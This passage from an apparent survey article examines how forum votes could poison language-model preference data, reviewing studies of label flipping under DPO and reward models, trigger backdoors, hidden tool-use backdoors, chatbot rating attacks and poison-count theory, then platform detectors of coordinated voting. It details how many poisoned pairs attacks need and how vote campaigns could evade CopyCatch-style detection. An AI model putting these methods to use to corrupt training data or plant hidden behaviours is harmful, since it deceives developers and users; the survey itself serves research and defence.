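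With a trigger and randomly chosen pairs, DPO models became harmful when about 4–5% of the data was poisoned, much like the earlier PPO models. Pathmanathan and colleagues got a similar effect with only 0.5% of the data by training a model on clean data, finding the pairs where it favoured the preferred reply most strongly, and flipping those. After five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the answers of a Llama 2 model poisoned this way at 3.42 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, compared with 2.26 for the same number of random flips. After two passes, the scores were 2.09 and 1.99, so the 0.5% figure depends on long training.

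Without a trigger, the attack had to flip about 25% of the labels, even when they were carefully selected. This had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which leaves no overall preference for harmless answers in the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues call 25% impractical in the real world. Someone manipulating votes across the whole of SHP could not flip that share, but a campaign aimed at one small subject might manage it there.

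Choosing the best pairs to poison requires the finished dataset and a model trained on it, and the choice doesn't carry over well to other models. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's top pairs had almost no overlap with either. A forum attacker has to act before the dataset exists and usually can't know which model a developer will train.

Reward models can be more sensitive to well-chosen flips. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerning safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and picked out 32 features related to safety. This let them rank the pairs by how strongly each one rewards safe behaviour. They flipped the highest-ranked pairs, trained new reward models,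 and tested them on RewardBench. The results for the larger model were as follows:

| Labels flipped | Safety score, random flips | Safety score, selected flips | Chat score, selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | 94.7 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 1% | 94.5 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| 2.5% | 93.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 |
| 5% | 93.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Random flips barely affected safety, which fits the idea that aimless vote manipulation mostly adds noise. Flipping around 500 selected pairs, 0.5% of the data, lowered the model's safety score by 8 points. General chat scores stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the damage. A cruder method, flipping the pairs with the largest gap in reward, also lowered safety, but at 5% of the data it cut the chat score to 54.5, a drop a developer would notice.

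This attack adds no text and needs no trigger, so votes could make the same changes in a dataset that ignores posting times. They couldn't in SHP, because its timestamp rule doesn't allow flips. Choosing which pairs to flip would be difficult. Shi and colleagues had the complete dataset and a trained reward model, and could flip any label without casting votes. On a forum, the pairs that most clearly reward safety may well have been decided by the widest margins, so the most useful flips would take the most votes. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so it does not show how much of the damage would carry over to a language model.

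### Learned preferences that barely change the answers

Work from 2026 suggests that this last step loses much of the effect, at least when developers train on preference pairs alone. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two language models by DPO on partly poisoned data. In 10% of the pairs, the preferred answer was hostile to AI and the rejected answer was similar but not hostile. These poisoned pairs all concerned AI and used no secret phrase. They tested whether the models would be hostile about AI in new conversations.

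After training, both models gave the hostile answer a higher probability than the neutral one in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, up from less than 7% before. But when they wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI, the share of hostile answers rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to only 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains a relative preference. Suppose a model would write the planted reply once in a million attempts and the ordinary reply once in 100,000. If training makes the ordinary reply a hundred times rarer and doesn't change how often the model writes the planted one, the planted reply becomes ten times as likely as the ordinary one. The loss falls a great deal, but the model still writes the planted reply only once in a million attempts. Memorisation may also explain part of the gap, because the 99% figure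 comes from pairs the models had trained on.

A campaign about one product would resemble this setup more than a trigger attack, since ordinary questions about the subject bring out the effect. But a poison ratio of 10% is far higher than anyone is likely to achieve in a large forum dataset, and the attacker controlled both replies in every poisoned pair. The modest results are mildly reassuring for dataset builders.

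Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, compared reward models and language models more directly by training both on the same 1,000 pairs. In each pair, the answer marked as better gave plausible but harmful advice about either medicine or money, and the other gave sound advice. The reward models were strong, with 8 billion parameters and earlier training on 26 million pairs. Before the extra training, they scored the harmful answer higher in none of the 799 test pairs, and afterwards they did so in roughly 88–98%.

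The damage spread well beyond the training subject. After training on medical pairs alone, one reward model preferred harmful advice in every test pair about safety at home, 97% of those about law and 55% of those about relationships. A bias learned in one advice forum could therefore affect others, at least if it is as general as a preference for bad advice. The effect was weaker on broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the reward models preferred the harmful answer in 17% or 37% of pairs, depending on the training subject. Scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell by only about 5 points.

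Part of the explanation may be that any narrow extra training reduces the differences between a reward model's scores. When Puri and Prakash trained one to prefer polite medical answers, using data that contained no harmful advice, its average margin in favour of sound advice shrank from 37 points to 3. When margins are that small, a modest shift towards harmful advice can reverse them.

The language models changed much less. After DPO on the same pairs, Llama-3.1-8B assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in around 70% of test pairs, up from 25%, and Qwen3-8B did so in about 30%, up from 23%. None of the DPO-trained models' 800 answers to general questions was misaligned. Training the models simply to imitate the harmful answers made between 1.2% and 8% of their answers misaligned.

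These figures don't translate into a poison ratio, because every pair in the extra training was poisoned. A forum attacker's pairs would be mixed with many genuine ones. The attack is more relevant to a developer who adapts a finished reward model with a small set of forum pairs on one subject, but even then the attacker would need to control most of the votes.

Some recent results on DPO are more severe. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that poisoning only 2% of the pairs achieved high success rates against two Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text. The attack generates many candidate pairs and keeps those expected to shift the model's preferences most, which requires access to the model. Someone who only manipulates votes on existing comments cannot select pairs this way.

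### Poison in more than one training stage

Developers normally train a model by imitation first and then on preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that poison both stages, using a trigger phrase and models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning the imitation data alone looked harmless by the end of training, because clean preference training pushed the attack's success rate close to zero.

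With DPO, poisoning both the preference pairs and the imitation data worked better than poisoning the pairs alone. On the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the imitation data gave 100%. The second attack also used fewer poisoned examples, because the 0.5% refers only to the 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. That is about 23 examples, whereas 0.5% of the preference data would be more than 200 pairs.

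With a separate reward model and PPO, poisoning only the reward model's pairs or only the refusal examples failed. Even when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the pairs, the language model almost never misbehaved. When they also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, the larger models misbehaved, but the smallest did not. This fits the 5.3% threshold in the SHP experiment, since imitation training makes the model write the bad answers that the reward model can then reward.

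This result fits less well with Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned the imitation data in their main experiments but wrote that their attack also works when that data is clean. The two teams used different models and settings, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

The attackers here write prompts and answers and add a trigger, none of which a voter can do. But the interaction between training stages could make forum data riskier than tests of preference pairs alone suggest. If a developer takes both the examples to imitate and the preference pairs from the same Reddit threads, one set of fake votes could affect the model at both stages.

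### An attacker who can only vote

Many chatbots let users rate answers, and some companies train on the ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only prompt the chatbot and rate its answers. The attacker asks it to reply with either a true statement or a false one, chosen at random, then upvotes the false statement or downvotes the true one. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may start to repeat the false statement to people who ask ordinary questions.

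The experiments simulated this attack on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly using KTO, which learns from single ratings instead of pairs. In a typical run, 200 of 2,000 ratings came from the attacker. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. It was still 73% when 100 malicious ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, so adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack.

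Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model reverted to its original answers about the animal and the financial news at the usual doses. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Their figures show a much weaker effect under DPO, about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, although they describe it as comparable.

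Insecure code was the exception. After the attack, 60% of the model's programs skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website, even though the coding requests were open-ended. Hillel and colleagues think this worked better because the model could already write such code and the attack only had to make it more likely to do so, whereas the animal was new to it. If they are right, fake forum votes would probably be better at strengthening a habit a model already has, such as recommending a well-known brand or sounding confident, than at teaching it something new.

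An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers can't dictate what it writes, except by offering it a choice, while a forum attacker can post a comment that says anything. But the chatbot user chooses the question, and each rating can become a training label by itself, whereas a Reddit vote is added to everyone else's and may not change any preference pair. Ratings also apply to the chatbot's own recent answers, which Lambert says developers prefer to train on. Using the rating buttons may therefore be a more direct way to change a chatbot than voting on Reddit, provided the company trains on the ratings without much checking.

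## How many pairs an attacker needs

Most of these experiments measure poison as a share of the training data and use a dataset of one size, so they can't show whether an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned pairs to corrupt a dataset ten times as large. Forum datasets vary enormously in size. For example, 3,500 pairs are 1% of SHP's training set but only 0.02% of the 15 million pairs that Wang and colleagues built from Stack Exchange. Very large datasets are fairly safe if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs, but if it depends on the number, they are no safer than small ones and give an attacker more threads to target.

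### What one flipped label does

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out the mathematics of flipped labels for a simplified language model trained by DPO. The model is log-linear, which means it describes each reply by a fixed list of numbers, called features, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, and adds up the results. Replies with a higher total are more likely. Training changes only the weights, whereas in a real language model it changes the features too.

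θ is the list of weights. For pair i, Δψᵢ is the features of the first reply minus those of the second, and the label oᵢ is +1 if the first reply won and −1 if the second did. β is DPO's constant, as before. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight. Training stops when the gradients of all the pairs add up to zero, apart from a small penalty that keeps the weights near the reference model's.

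Let u be the strength with which DPO currently favours the first reply, so that σ(u) is the predicted chance that people prefer it. The gradient of pair i is

−oᵢ β σ(−oᵢu) Δψᵢ with the original label, and

+oᵢ β σ(oᵢu) Δψᵢ with the flipped label.

Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, subtracting the first line from the second leaves oᵢβΔψᵢ, which does not depend on the weights. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount at any point in training, and an attacker who knows the features can calculate the shift in advance.

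Suppose there is only one feature, which is 1 if a reply recommends a certain brand and 0 if it doesn't. In 1,000 pairs, the first reply recommends the brand and the second doesn't, and the recommendation wins 400 times. Trained on this data, the model predicts a 40% preference for recommendations. The attacker wants 60%. At that target, each pair the brand won has a slope of −0.4β and each pair it lost has a slope of 0.6β. If β is 0.1 and the small penalty is left out, the total is

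0.1 × (600 × 0.6 − 400 × 0.4) = 20.

This total is the gradient of the clean data at the attacker's target. Yang and colleagues write this gradient as g†. Because it isn't zero, training on the clean data would move the model away from the target. Flipping a pair the brand lost shifts the gradient by −0.1, so 200 flips cancel it exactly. Counting wins gives the same answer, since 200 flips turn 400 wins into 600.

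With hundreds of features, the shifts have to cancel g† in every feature at once, and a flip that helps with one feature may disturb the others. The attacker can also flip each pair only once. Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The minimum number of flips

The length of a list of numbers, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Yang and colleagues assume that each reply's features have a length of at most 1. The difference between two replies then has a length of at most 2, and one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. An attacker therefore needs at least

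‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. In the brand example this is 20 / (2 × 0.1) = 100. The true number is 200, because the two replies differ by 1 and not by the maximum of 2. If the attacker will accept a remaining gradient of length ε, the minimum falls to (‖g†‖ − ε) / (2β).

A sharper test also considers the directions of the shifts. Let B be the length of the longest shift, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same or opposite directions. No attack with K flips can succeed if

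(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1)).

For example, ten shifts of length 1 add up to a length of 10 if they all point the same way, but only to about 3.2 if they are at right angles to each other. When the inequality holds, it certifies that no choice of K flips reaches the target, but its failure doesn't prove that an attack exists. The certificate covers one target at a time, so a defender has to guess what the attacker wants, and it doesn't cover attacks that add pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the same fixed shift to design a defence that trains without the K most influential pairs.

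### Tests on the Stanford dataset

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on SHP. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each reply into 768 features, and trained a log-linear model on 20,000 pairs. They then took 50 pairs, picked seven at random, and set the target to the result of flipping those seven. They used two search programs to identify the seven pairs from the target. The first was a greedy search that repeatedly picked the pair whose shift best matched the remaining gap. The second treated the problem as a search for the nearest point on a grid with many dimensions. Both found all seven, the greedy one in about 1/7,000 of a second and the other in 0.7 seconds.

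The model trained on the flipped labels was 0.224 away from one trained on clean labels and only about 0.012 from the intended target. These distances are based on the differences between the probabilities that the models assign to replies.

In a larger test with ten flips hidden among 401 pairs, the greedy program could make up to 15 picks. It did better, with fewer wrong picks, on a subset chosen so that the pairs were dissimilar (μ = 0.263) than on a random one (μ = 0.807). Similarity therefore makes the right flips harder to identify, but it also leaves room for stronger attacks. If every shift had length 1, the certificate would limit ten flips to a combined length of 5.8 in the dissimilar subset and 9.1 in the random one.

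These results don't show that an attacker could reach a real target with only a few flips. Yang and colleagues built every target from a few flips, so a small solution always existed. An attacker who starts with a goal, such as praise for a brand, may need thousands of flips, or no set of flips may work. The subsets were also tiny, so seven flips made up 14% of the smaller one. The distance to the target hardly changed even when a program picked the wrong flips, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small subsets. The figure of 0.012 is therefore weak evidence that finding the right flips matters.

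The simulated attacker also knew the finished dataset and the model's features, which a forum voter does not know. The pairs came from SHP, but votes could not have made these changes because the timestamp rule prevents flips. The minimum also needs adjusting for this data. With β set to 1, the longest shift was 3.47 instead of the assumed maximum of 2, so the minimum is ‖g†‖ divided by 3.47.

For a real neural network, the formula for the shift still holds, but the shift changes as the weights change. If the flips cancel the gradient at the target, training can stop there, but it may settle elsewhere. A reward model with fixed features has the same constant shift, without the β. The reward model's effect on a language model depends on a further training step that the theory doesn't cover.

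### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds pairs to a clean dataset. This attacker is even more powerful, with full knowledge of the training setup and the ability to write a pair with any difference in features. For DPO, they prove that a number of added pairs of roughly

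(nβ + λ) × C

is enough, where n is the number of clean pairs, λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its reference, and C depends mainly on how far the target is from what the clean data would produce. For large datasets, doubling the clean data doubles this number.

The theorem shows that a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset is enough for an attack, but fewer might be enough. Yang and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as proof that an attacker *needs* that many. Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum for DPO of L − n, where n is the number of clean pairs and L depends on the distance between the target and the reference model. If L were 10,000, an attacker facing 4,000 clean pairs would need at least 6,000 more. With the same L, the formula gives a negative number for SHP's 349,000 pairs, so it sets no useful minimum.

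The argument about flips fills part of this gap. If features have length at most 1, an added pair also contributes less than 2β to the gradient, so reaching an exact target takes more than ‖g†‖ / (2β) added pairs. Since g† is a sum over all the clean pairs, it roughly doubles if the dataset doubles and the new pairs resemble the old ones, and so does the minimum number of added pairs. For a fixed target that the clean data opposes, the number of poisoned pairs must therefore grow in proportion to the dataset.

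Added pairs are also weaker than flips. In the brand example, a flip shifts the gradient by 0.1, but once the model predicts a 60% preference for the brand, an added win contributes only 0.04. The attacker needs 500 of them, which makes 900 wins in 1,500 pairs. Removing pairs the brand lost falls in between. Suppose m pairs compare the two kinds of reply, the attacker's side wins a share p of them, and the attacker wants a share q. The attack takes m(q − p) flips, m(1 − p/q) removals or m(q − p)/(1 − q) additions. Starting from 400 wins in 1,000 pairs, these formulas give:

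| Wanted share of wins | Labels to flip | Lost pairs to remove | Won pairs to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 334 | 500 |
| 75% | 350 | 467 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 500 | 556 | 5,000 |

The attacker has to add many more pairs at the bottom of the table because a pair hardly affects a model that already ranks its two responses the same way. An attacker on SHP who wants a strong bias may therefore do better to use votes to remove unfavourable pairs than to keep adding favourable ones. The number of votes needed per pair would still depend on the scores in each thread.

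All three formulas are proportional to m, the number of pairs in which one reply recommends the brand and the other doesn't. Adding a million pairs about gardening to the dataset leaves m unchanged, so in this simple model the attacker needs exactly as many pairs as before.

### When a fixed number is enough

In experiments on backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same as models and their training data grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models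 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were equal to only 0.00016% of that larger amount.

The same pattern appeared when researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones. The added examples were harmless instructions that didn't contradict the poison, which helps explain the result. For every poisoned example, the researchers also included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the number of these refusals didn't grow with the ordinary data.

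The number of pairs an attacker needs varies by task. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use a software tool, varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was no longer hidden, so the amount of clean data still limited the attacker in this respect.

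Both sets of experiments trained models to imitate text. Nobody appears to have run similar experiments on preference pairs, varying the number of poisoned pairs and the size of the dataset separately. Sanderson and colleagues found that flipping labels on prompts with a trigger had a 100% success rate under DPO once they poisoned 2% of the pairs, even without poisoning the imitation data. But their dataset had a fixed size, so the threshold could equally be 2% of the pairs or a little over 800 pairs.

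The closest evidence on human feedback comes from Hillel and colleagues, although they simulated single chatbot ratings rather than pairs. Cutting the malicious share from 10% to about 1% only slightly weakened the fake-news attack on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share.

An attack's success also depends on which pairs the attacker poisons. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the pairs in a trigger attack on Mistral 7B, flipping selected pairs produced a score of 3.59 on a measure of harm, compared with 0.08 for random pairs. At 0.5%, selecting pairs gave no advantage over random flips.

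### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Work | Attack | Goal | Type of training | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Flips labels | One exact model | DPO with fixed features | At least ‖g†‖/(2β), which usually grows with the data |
| Nika and colleagues | Adds pairs | A model close to a chosen one | DPO or a reward model, with fixed features | A number proportional to the data is enough |
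| Souly and colleagues | Adds text with a trigger | One behaviour after the trigger | Imitation, in neural networks | Nearly constant |
| *SilentCall* | Adds examples of hidden tool use | One hidden behaviour | Imitation, in a neural network | Nearly constant, but higher |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Flips labels on prompts with a trigger | Harmful answers after the trigger | DPO, in neural networks | 2% of one dataset |

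The attacker's goal probably explains most of the difference. An exact target specifies the model's behaviour on every input, so every clean pair that conflicts with it counteracts the attack. A trigger phrase appears in no clean example, so the attacker has no conflicting data to overcome. Nika and colleagues' formulas show that, without clean data, the number of pairs needed for DPO depends only on the penalty λ and on how far the target is from the reference model. An attacker targeting a behaviour that the clean data never covers is in much the same position.

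This would also explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison far more data without a trigger than with one. When they wanted a model to be harmful in general, every unpoisoned pair in their harmlessness data trained it to be harmless.

The number of pairs an attacker needs also depends on the type of model. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compared models with fixed features to models that learn their own, using a simple classification task. With fixed features, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same result. With learned features, the trigger has to be only about three times as strong, because training builds a detector for it. Both theories of preference poisoning assume fixed features, so they may overestimate how many pairs an attack on a real language model takes, at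 least when the model has something distinctive to detect.

The number of pairs needed may also depend on the training stage. Training a model to imitate planted text directly makes that text more likely, whereas the preferences that Wu and colleagues planted through DPO carried over only partly to what the models wrote. The theories give the number of pairs needed to produce a set of preferences, but changing what a chatbot writes may take more pairs.

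### What applies to forum votes

The most useful quantity for a forum voter is probably m, the number of genuine pairs that are relevant to the same choice. How votes can change those pairs depends on the dataset.

In SHP and the Reddit part of SHP-2, votes add and remove pairs, so the last two columns of the brand table apply. If 1,000 genuine pairs already compare recommendations of a popular brand with other replies, raising the brand's share of wins from 40% to 60% takes 500 new pairs. For an obscure supplement with 20 such pairs, the same shift takes ten. A neural network would probably learn little from ten pairs, given that Souly and colleagues saw no effect from 100 documents even with a conspicuous trigger. A realistic campaign might need a few hundred pairs to have any effect, and more if there are many genuine pairs to offset. This estimate is an inference from other kinds of training,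 because nobody has measured the minimum for forum pairs.

In datasets that ignore posting times, such as *StackExchange Paired*, votes can flip labels, so the first column applies and the attacker needs the fewest pairs. The minimum that Yang and colleagues proved is most relevant for these datasets.

If a developer trains a model to imitate the top comments, as Kim and colleagues did, the results on fixed numbers of poisoned examples are the most relevant. Votes don't add a trigger phrase, but the name of an obscure product could act somewhat like one, since hardly any other examples would mention it. Adding millions of comments on other subjects would then offer little protection.

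By contrast, an attacker who wants to change something general, such as how confident a chatbot sounds, has to outweigh many existing pairs, because confident and cautious replies compete in threads on every subject. If a million pairs contrast the two and the confident reply wins 40% of them, raising that to 60% takes 200,000 flipped pairs or 500,000 added ones. Both figures would rise in proportion to the size of the dataset.

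## How platforms detect coordinated voting

An attacker who wants to plant a few hundred preference pairs may need thousands of votes, and the attack works only if the forum doesn't cancel them. The forum's operator has the best chance of detecting these votes, because only the operator has the vote log. The log records which account voted on which item, when, and usually from which device and internet address. Reddit's moderators can't see it, which helps explain why those in Thinkst's test identified only 20 of the 50 fake accounts.

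Most detection methods treat the vote log as a graph in which each vote is a timestamped link between an account and a post or comment. A single fake upvote looks just like a sincere one, but people who run fake accounts have a limited number and have to reuse them, which leaves patterns that honest voters rarely produce.

### Accounts that vote in lockstep

In lockstep voting, many accounts vote on the same items at nearly the same times. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes how Facebook searched for this pattern in page likes. The rule flags a group of at least n accounts that all liked the same m or more pages, if the group's likes of each page fall within a set length of time. Each page has its own time window, so a group that likes one page in January and another in July can still match.

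Suppose five accounts upvote four posts on the same day, and the platform looks for at least three accounts that voted on at least three posts within ten minutes of one another.

| Account | Post P | Post Q | Post R | Post S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:01 | 13:20 | 18:05 | – |
| 2 | 9:03 | 13:22 | 18:09 | 21:40 |
| 3 | 9:06 | 13:27 | 18:11 | – |
| 4 | 9:04 | – | 20:30 | 21:15 |
| 5 | 11:50 | 13:25 | – | 22:10 |

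The search can start from any vote, such as account 2's upvote on P at 9:03. Accounts 1, 3 and 4 voted on P within five minutes of it. The program then looks for other posts where these four accounts voted close together. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 did so on Q and R, but account 4 skipped Q and voted on R more than two hours after the others. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 therefore voted close together on all three posts, which is enough to flag them as a group. Account 5 voted with the group only on Q, which could easily be chance.

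An attacker might try to break the pattern by having account 3 skip R. CopyCatch therefore has a looser version of the rule, which requires each account to match the group on only a set share of the items. If that share is two thirds, account 3 still counts as part of the group after skipping R, but accounts 4 and 5 don't, because they match on only one post in three.

No known method quickly finds every such group in a large graph, so Facebook's program started from randomly chosen likes and improved each group step by step. Investigators examined 22 of the groups it caught in February 2013 and found that all of them involved deceit. Malicious browser extensions had produced 13 and fake accounts five, so much of the fraud came through real people's accounts. In a test with planted attacks, one run of the program found nearly all the accounts in large attacks but did poorly on attacks of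 exactly the minimum size.

Beutel and colleagues also calculated what an attacker can still do if the program catches every group that fits the rule. Someone with N accounts who likes M pages one after another, each with as many accounts as possible, can quickly place

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

likes. They illustrate this with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. With 1,000 accounts and 100 pages, the formula gives 5,824 likes instead of 100,000. Four pages can get 1,000 likes each, but the other 96 get only 19 each. A cleverer plan might achieve more, and how much more is an open problem in mathematics.

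Nineteen votes can have a large effect in a comment thread, though 19 likes are of little use to a company that wants thousands of fans. In the earlier five-comment example, ten upvotes created two preference pairs. Under these limits, the same ten accounts could vote together in all 1,750 threads of the example campaign without triggering the rule. A platform could catch them with another rule that flags small groups sharing many items, since ten honest people would almost never all vote on the same 1,750 comments.

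The attacker could respond by picking ten accounts at random from a pool of 1,000 for each thread. Any two accounts in the pool would then vote together in 0.16 threads on average instead of 1,750. The whole pool would cost about $90 at the advertised price of nine cents for a new Reddit account, but giving each account a separate device and internet address would be harder than buying the accounts.

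Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, made use of those addresses. Their system, SynchroTrap, compares accounts two at a time. Two actions match if they happen at nearly the same time and either have the same target or come from the same address, depending on what the operator is looking for. If Aᵢ is the set of actions by account i, the similarity of accounts i and j is

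|Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ|,

the number of matches divided by the total number of actions, with each match counted once. In the table, accounts 1 and 3 match on everything, so their similarity is 1. Accounts 1 and 2 have a similarity of 3/4, because account 2 also voted on S. Accounts 1 and 4 have only 1/5. With a threshold of one half, the program links accounts 1, 2 and 3 and leaves out the other two.

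At Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns in August 2013. Security staff checked random samples of the accounts and confirmed that at least 99% were malicious. Facebook made the accounts' users solve puzzles to prove they were human and cancelled the actions that had matched those of other accounts in the group.

To avoid punishing innocent users, Facebook ignored groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, but a campaign in comment threads could be much smaller. An attacker can also spread votes out over time. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without being similar enough to be caught. In their example of one-hour windows over a week, that limit is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to matter.

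Slow attacks were expected to be unprofitable because customers who buy likes or followers usually want them by a deadline. This probably holds for most advertisers on Reddit. But someone who wants to poison a future dataset can spread ten votes over several weeks, as long as the votes arrive before anyone copies the thread.

### Dense groups and camouflage

Fake accounts can try to look normal by also voting on popular posts. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes a detection method that this camouflage doesn't weaken. In its simplest form, the method scores a group of accounts and items by dividing the number of votes within the group by its total number of accounts and items. If 20 accounts all vote on the same 30 comments, the score is 600/50 = 12. If each account also upvotes 100 popular posts, only 23% of its votes go to the 30 comments, but the group still scores 12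 because the extra votes fall outside it.

The full version gives each vote a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of votes the item has received, so that very popular items don't dominate. The weight depends on the item rather than the account because an account could otherwise make its fake votes count for less by casting many other votes.

To find a suspicious group, the program starts with every account and item and repeatedly removes whichever one leaves the remaining group with the highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring group it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group scores at least half as high as the best possible one.

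In a test on 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009, a program that detects densely linked groups picked out 4,031 accounts that followed 4,313 others, with 68% of all possible links present. Reviewers then judged random samples without knowing which accounts the program had chosen. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. A dense group is therefore a good reason to investigate but not proof of fraud.

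FRAUDAR ignores time, so spreading votes over several weeks doesn't help an attacker. But it looks for the densest groups, so it can miss fake votes that are sparser than the votes of an honest community. This is less of a problem where people rarely vote or review. In data from the travel site TripAdvisor, FRAUDAR was guaranteed to detect 50 fake accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 places unless they posted less than about one review per place.

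Voting on a busy subreddit is probably much denser. In the simple version, a campaign that puts ten votes on each comment can score at most 10, while 1,000 honest regular readers who each vote on 100 of the same 1,000 comments score 50. If the campaign's comments have 13 votes each in total, the weights narrow the gap to about three to one, but the honest readers still look more suspicious.

### Votes that pass through a trust network

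Another approach is to limit the effect of fake accounts without identifying them. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, Tran, Min and colleagues (2009) proposed SumUp, a system that uses links between people who trust each other. Every vote must travel along these links to a trusted collector, and each link can carry only a limited number of votes. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 accounts, but genuine users have made only three links to them. If each of those links can carry one vote, only three of the 1,000 votes count.

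The same limits would block honest votes near the collector, where many routes meet. SumUp therefore estimates how many honest votes to expect and distributes that many tickets outwards from the collector. A link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket that passed along it, so capacity falls from many votes near the collector to one on distant links. If the collector later reports a vote as fake, SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried it.

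Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on networks of YouTube and Flickr users. It collected more than 90% of the honest votes while limiting fake ones to about one per link between an honest user and the attacker. They also applied it to Digg, a news site where users voted on stories, and found hundreds of suspicious articles among those Digg had marked as popular. From a sample checked by hand, they estimated that at least half of the suspicious articles showed strong evidence of fake accounts.

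The limit holds only if attackers find it hard to get links from honest users, and if none of the links they do get is close to the collector. Tran and colleagues had in mind links based on friendships outside the site. Most people on Reddit use pseudonyms and talk to strangers, so the site has few such links.

Stolen accounts are also a problem because they still have their owners' friends. Cao and colleagues checked where a ranking based on Facebook friendships placed the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught. About 80% of the accounts that had installed malicious apps were in the bottom quarter. But some of those that had uploaded spam photos ranked high, presumably because attackers wanted accounts with many friends who would see the photos.

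### Fake stars on GitHub

Outsiders can rarely test these methods because platforms keep their vote logs private. GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, is an exception. Its users give projects stars, much like upvotes, and anyone can see who starred what and when. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents StarScout, a detector built using this public record.

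StarScout looks for accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else, and for accounts that act in lockstep. It finds the second kind by using CopyCatch to search for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which each project got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. It found about six million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep search.

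Fake accounts also star popular projects that never paid for it, apparently as camouflage. He and colleagues therefore counted a project as having a campaign only if more than 10% of all its stars were fake and, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total. These criteria left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. Campaigns surged in 2024, and in July about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had one.

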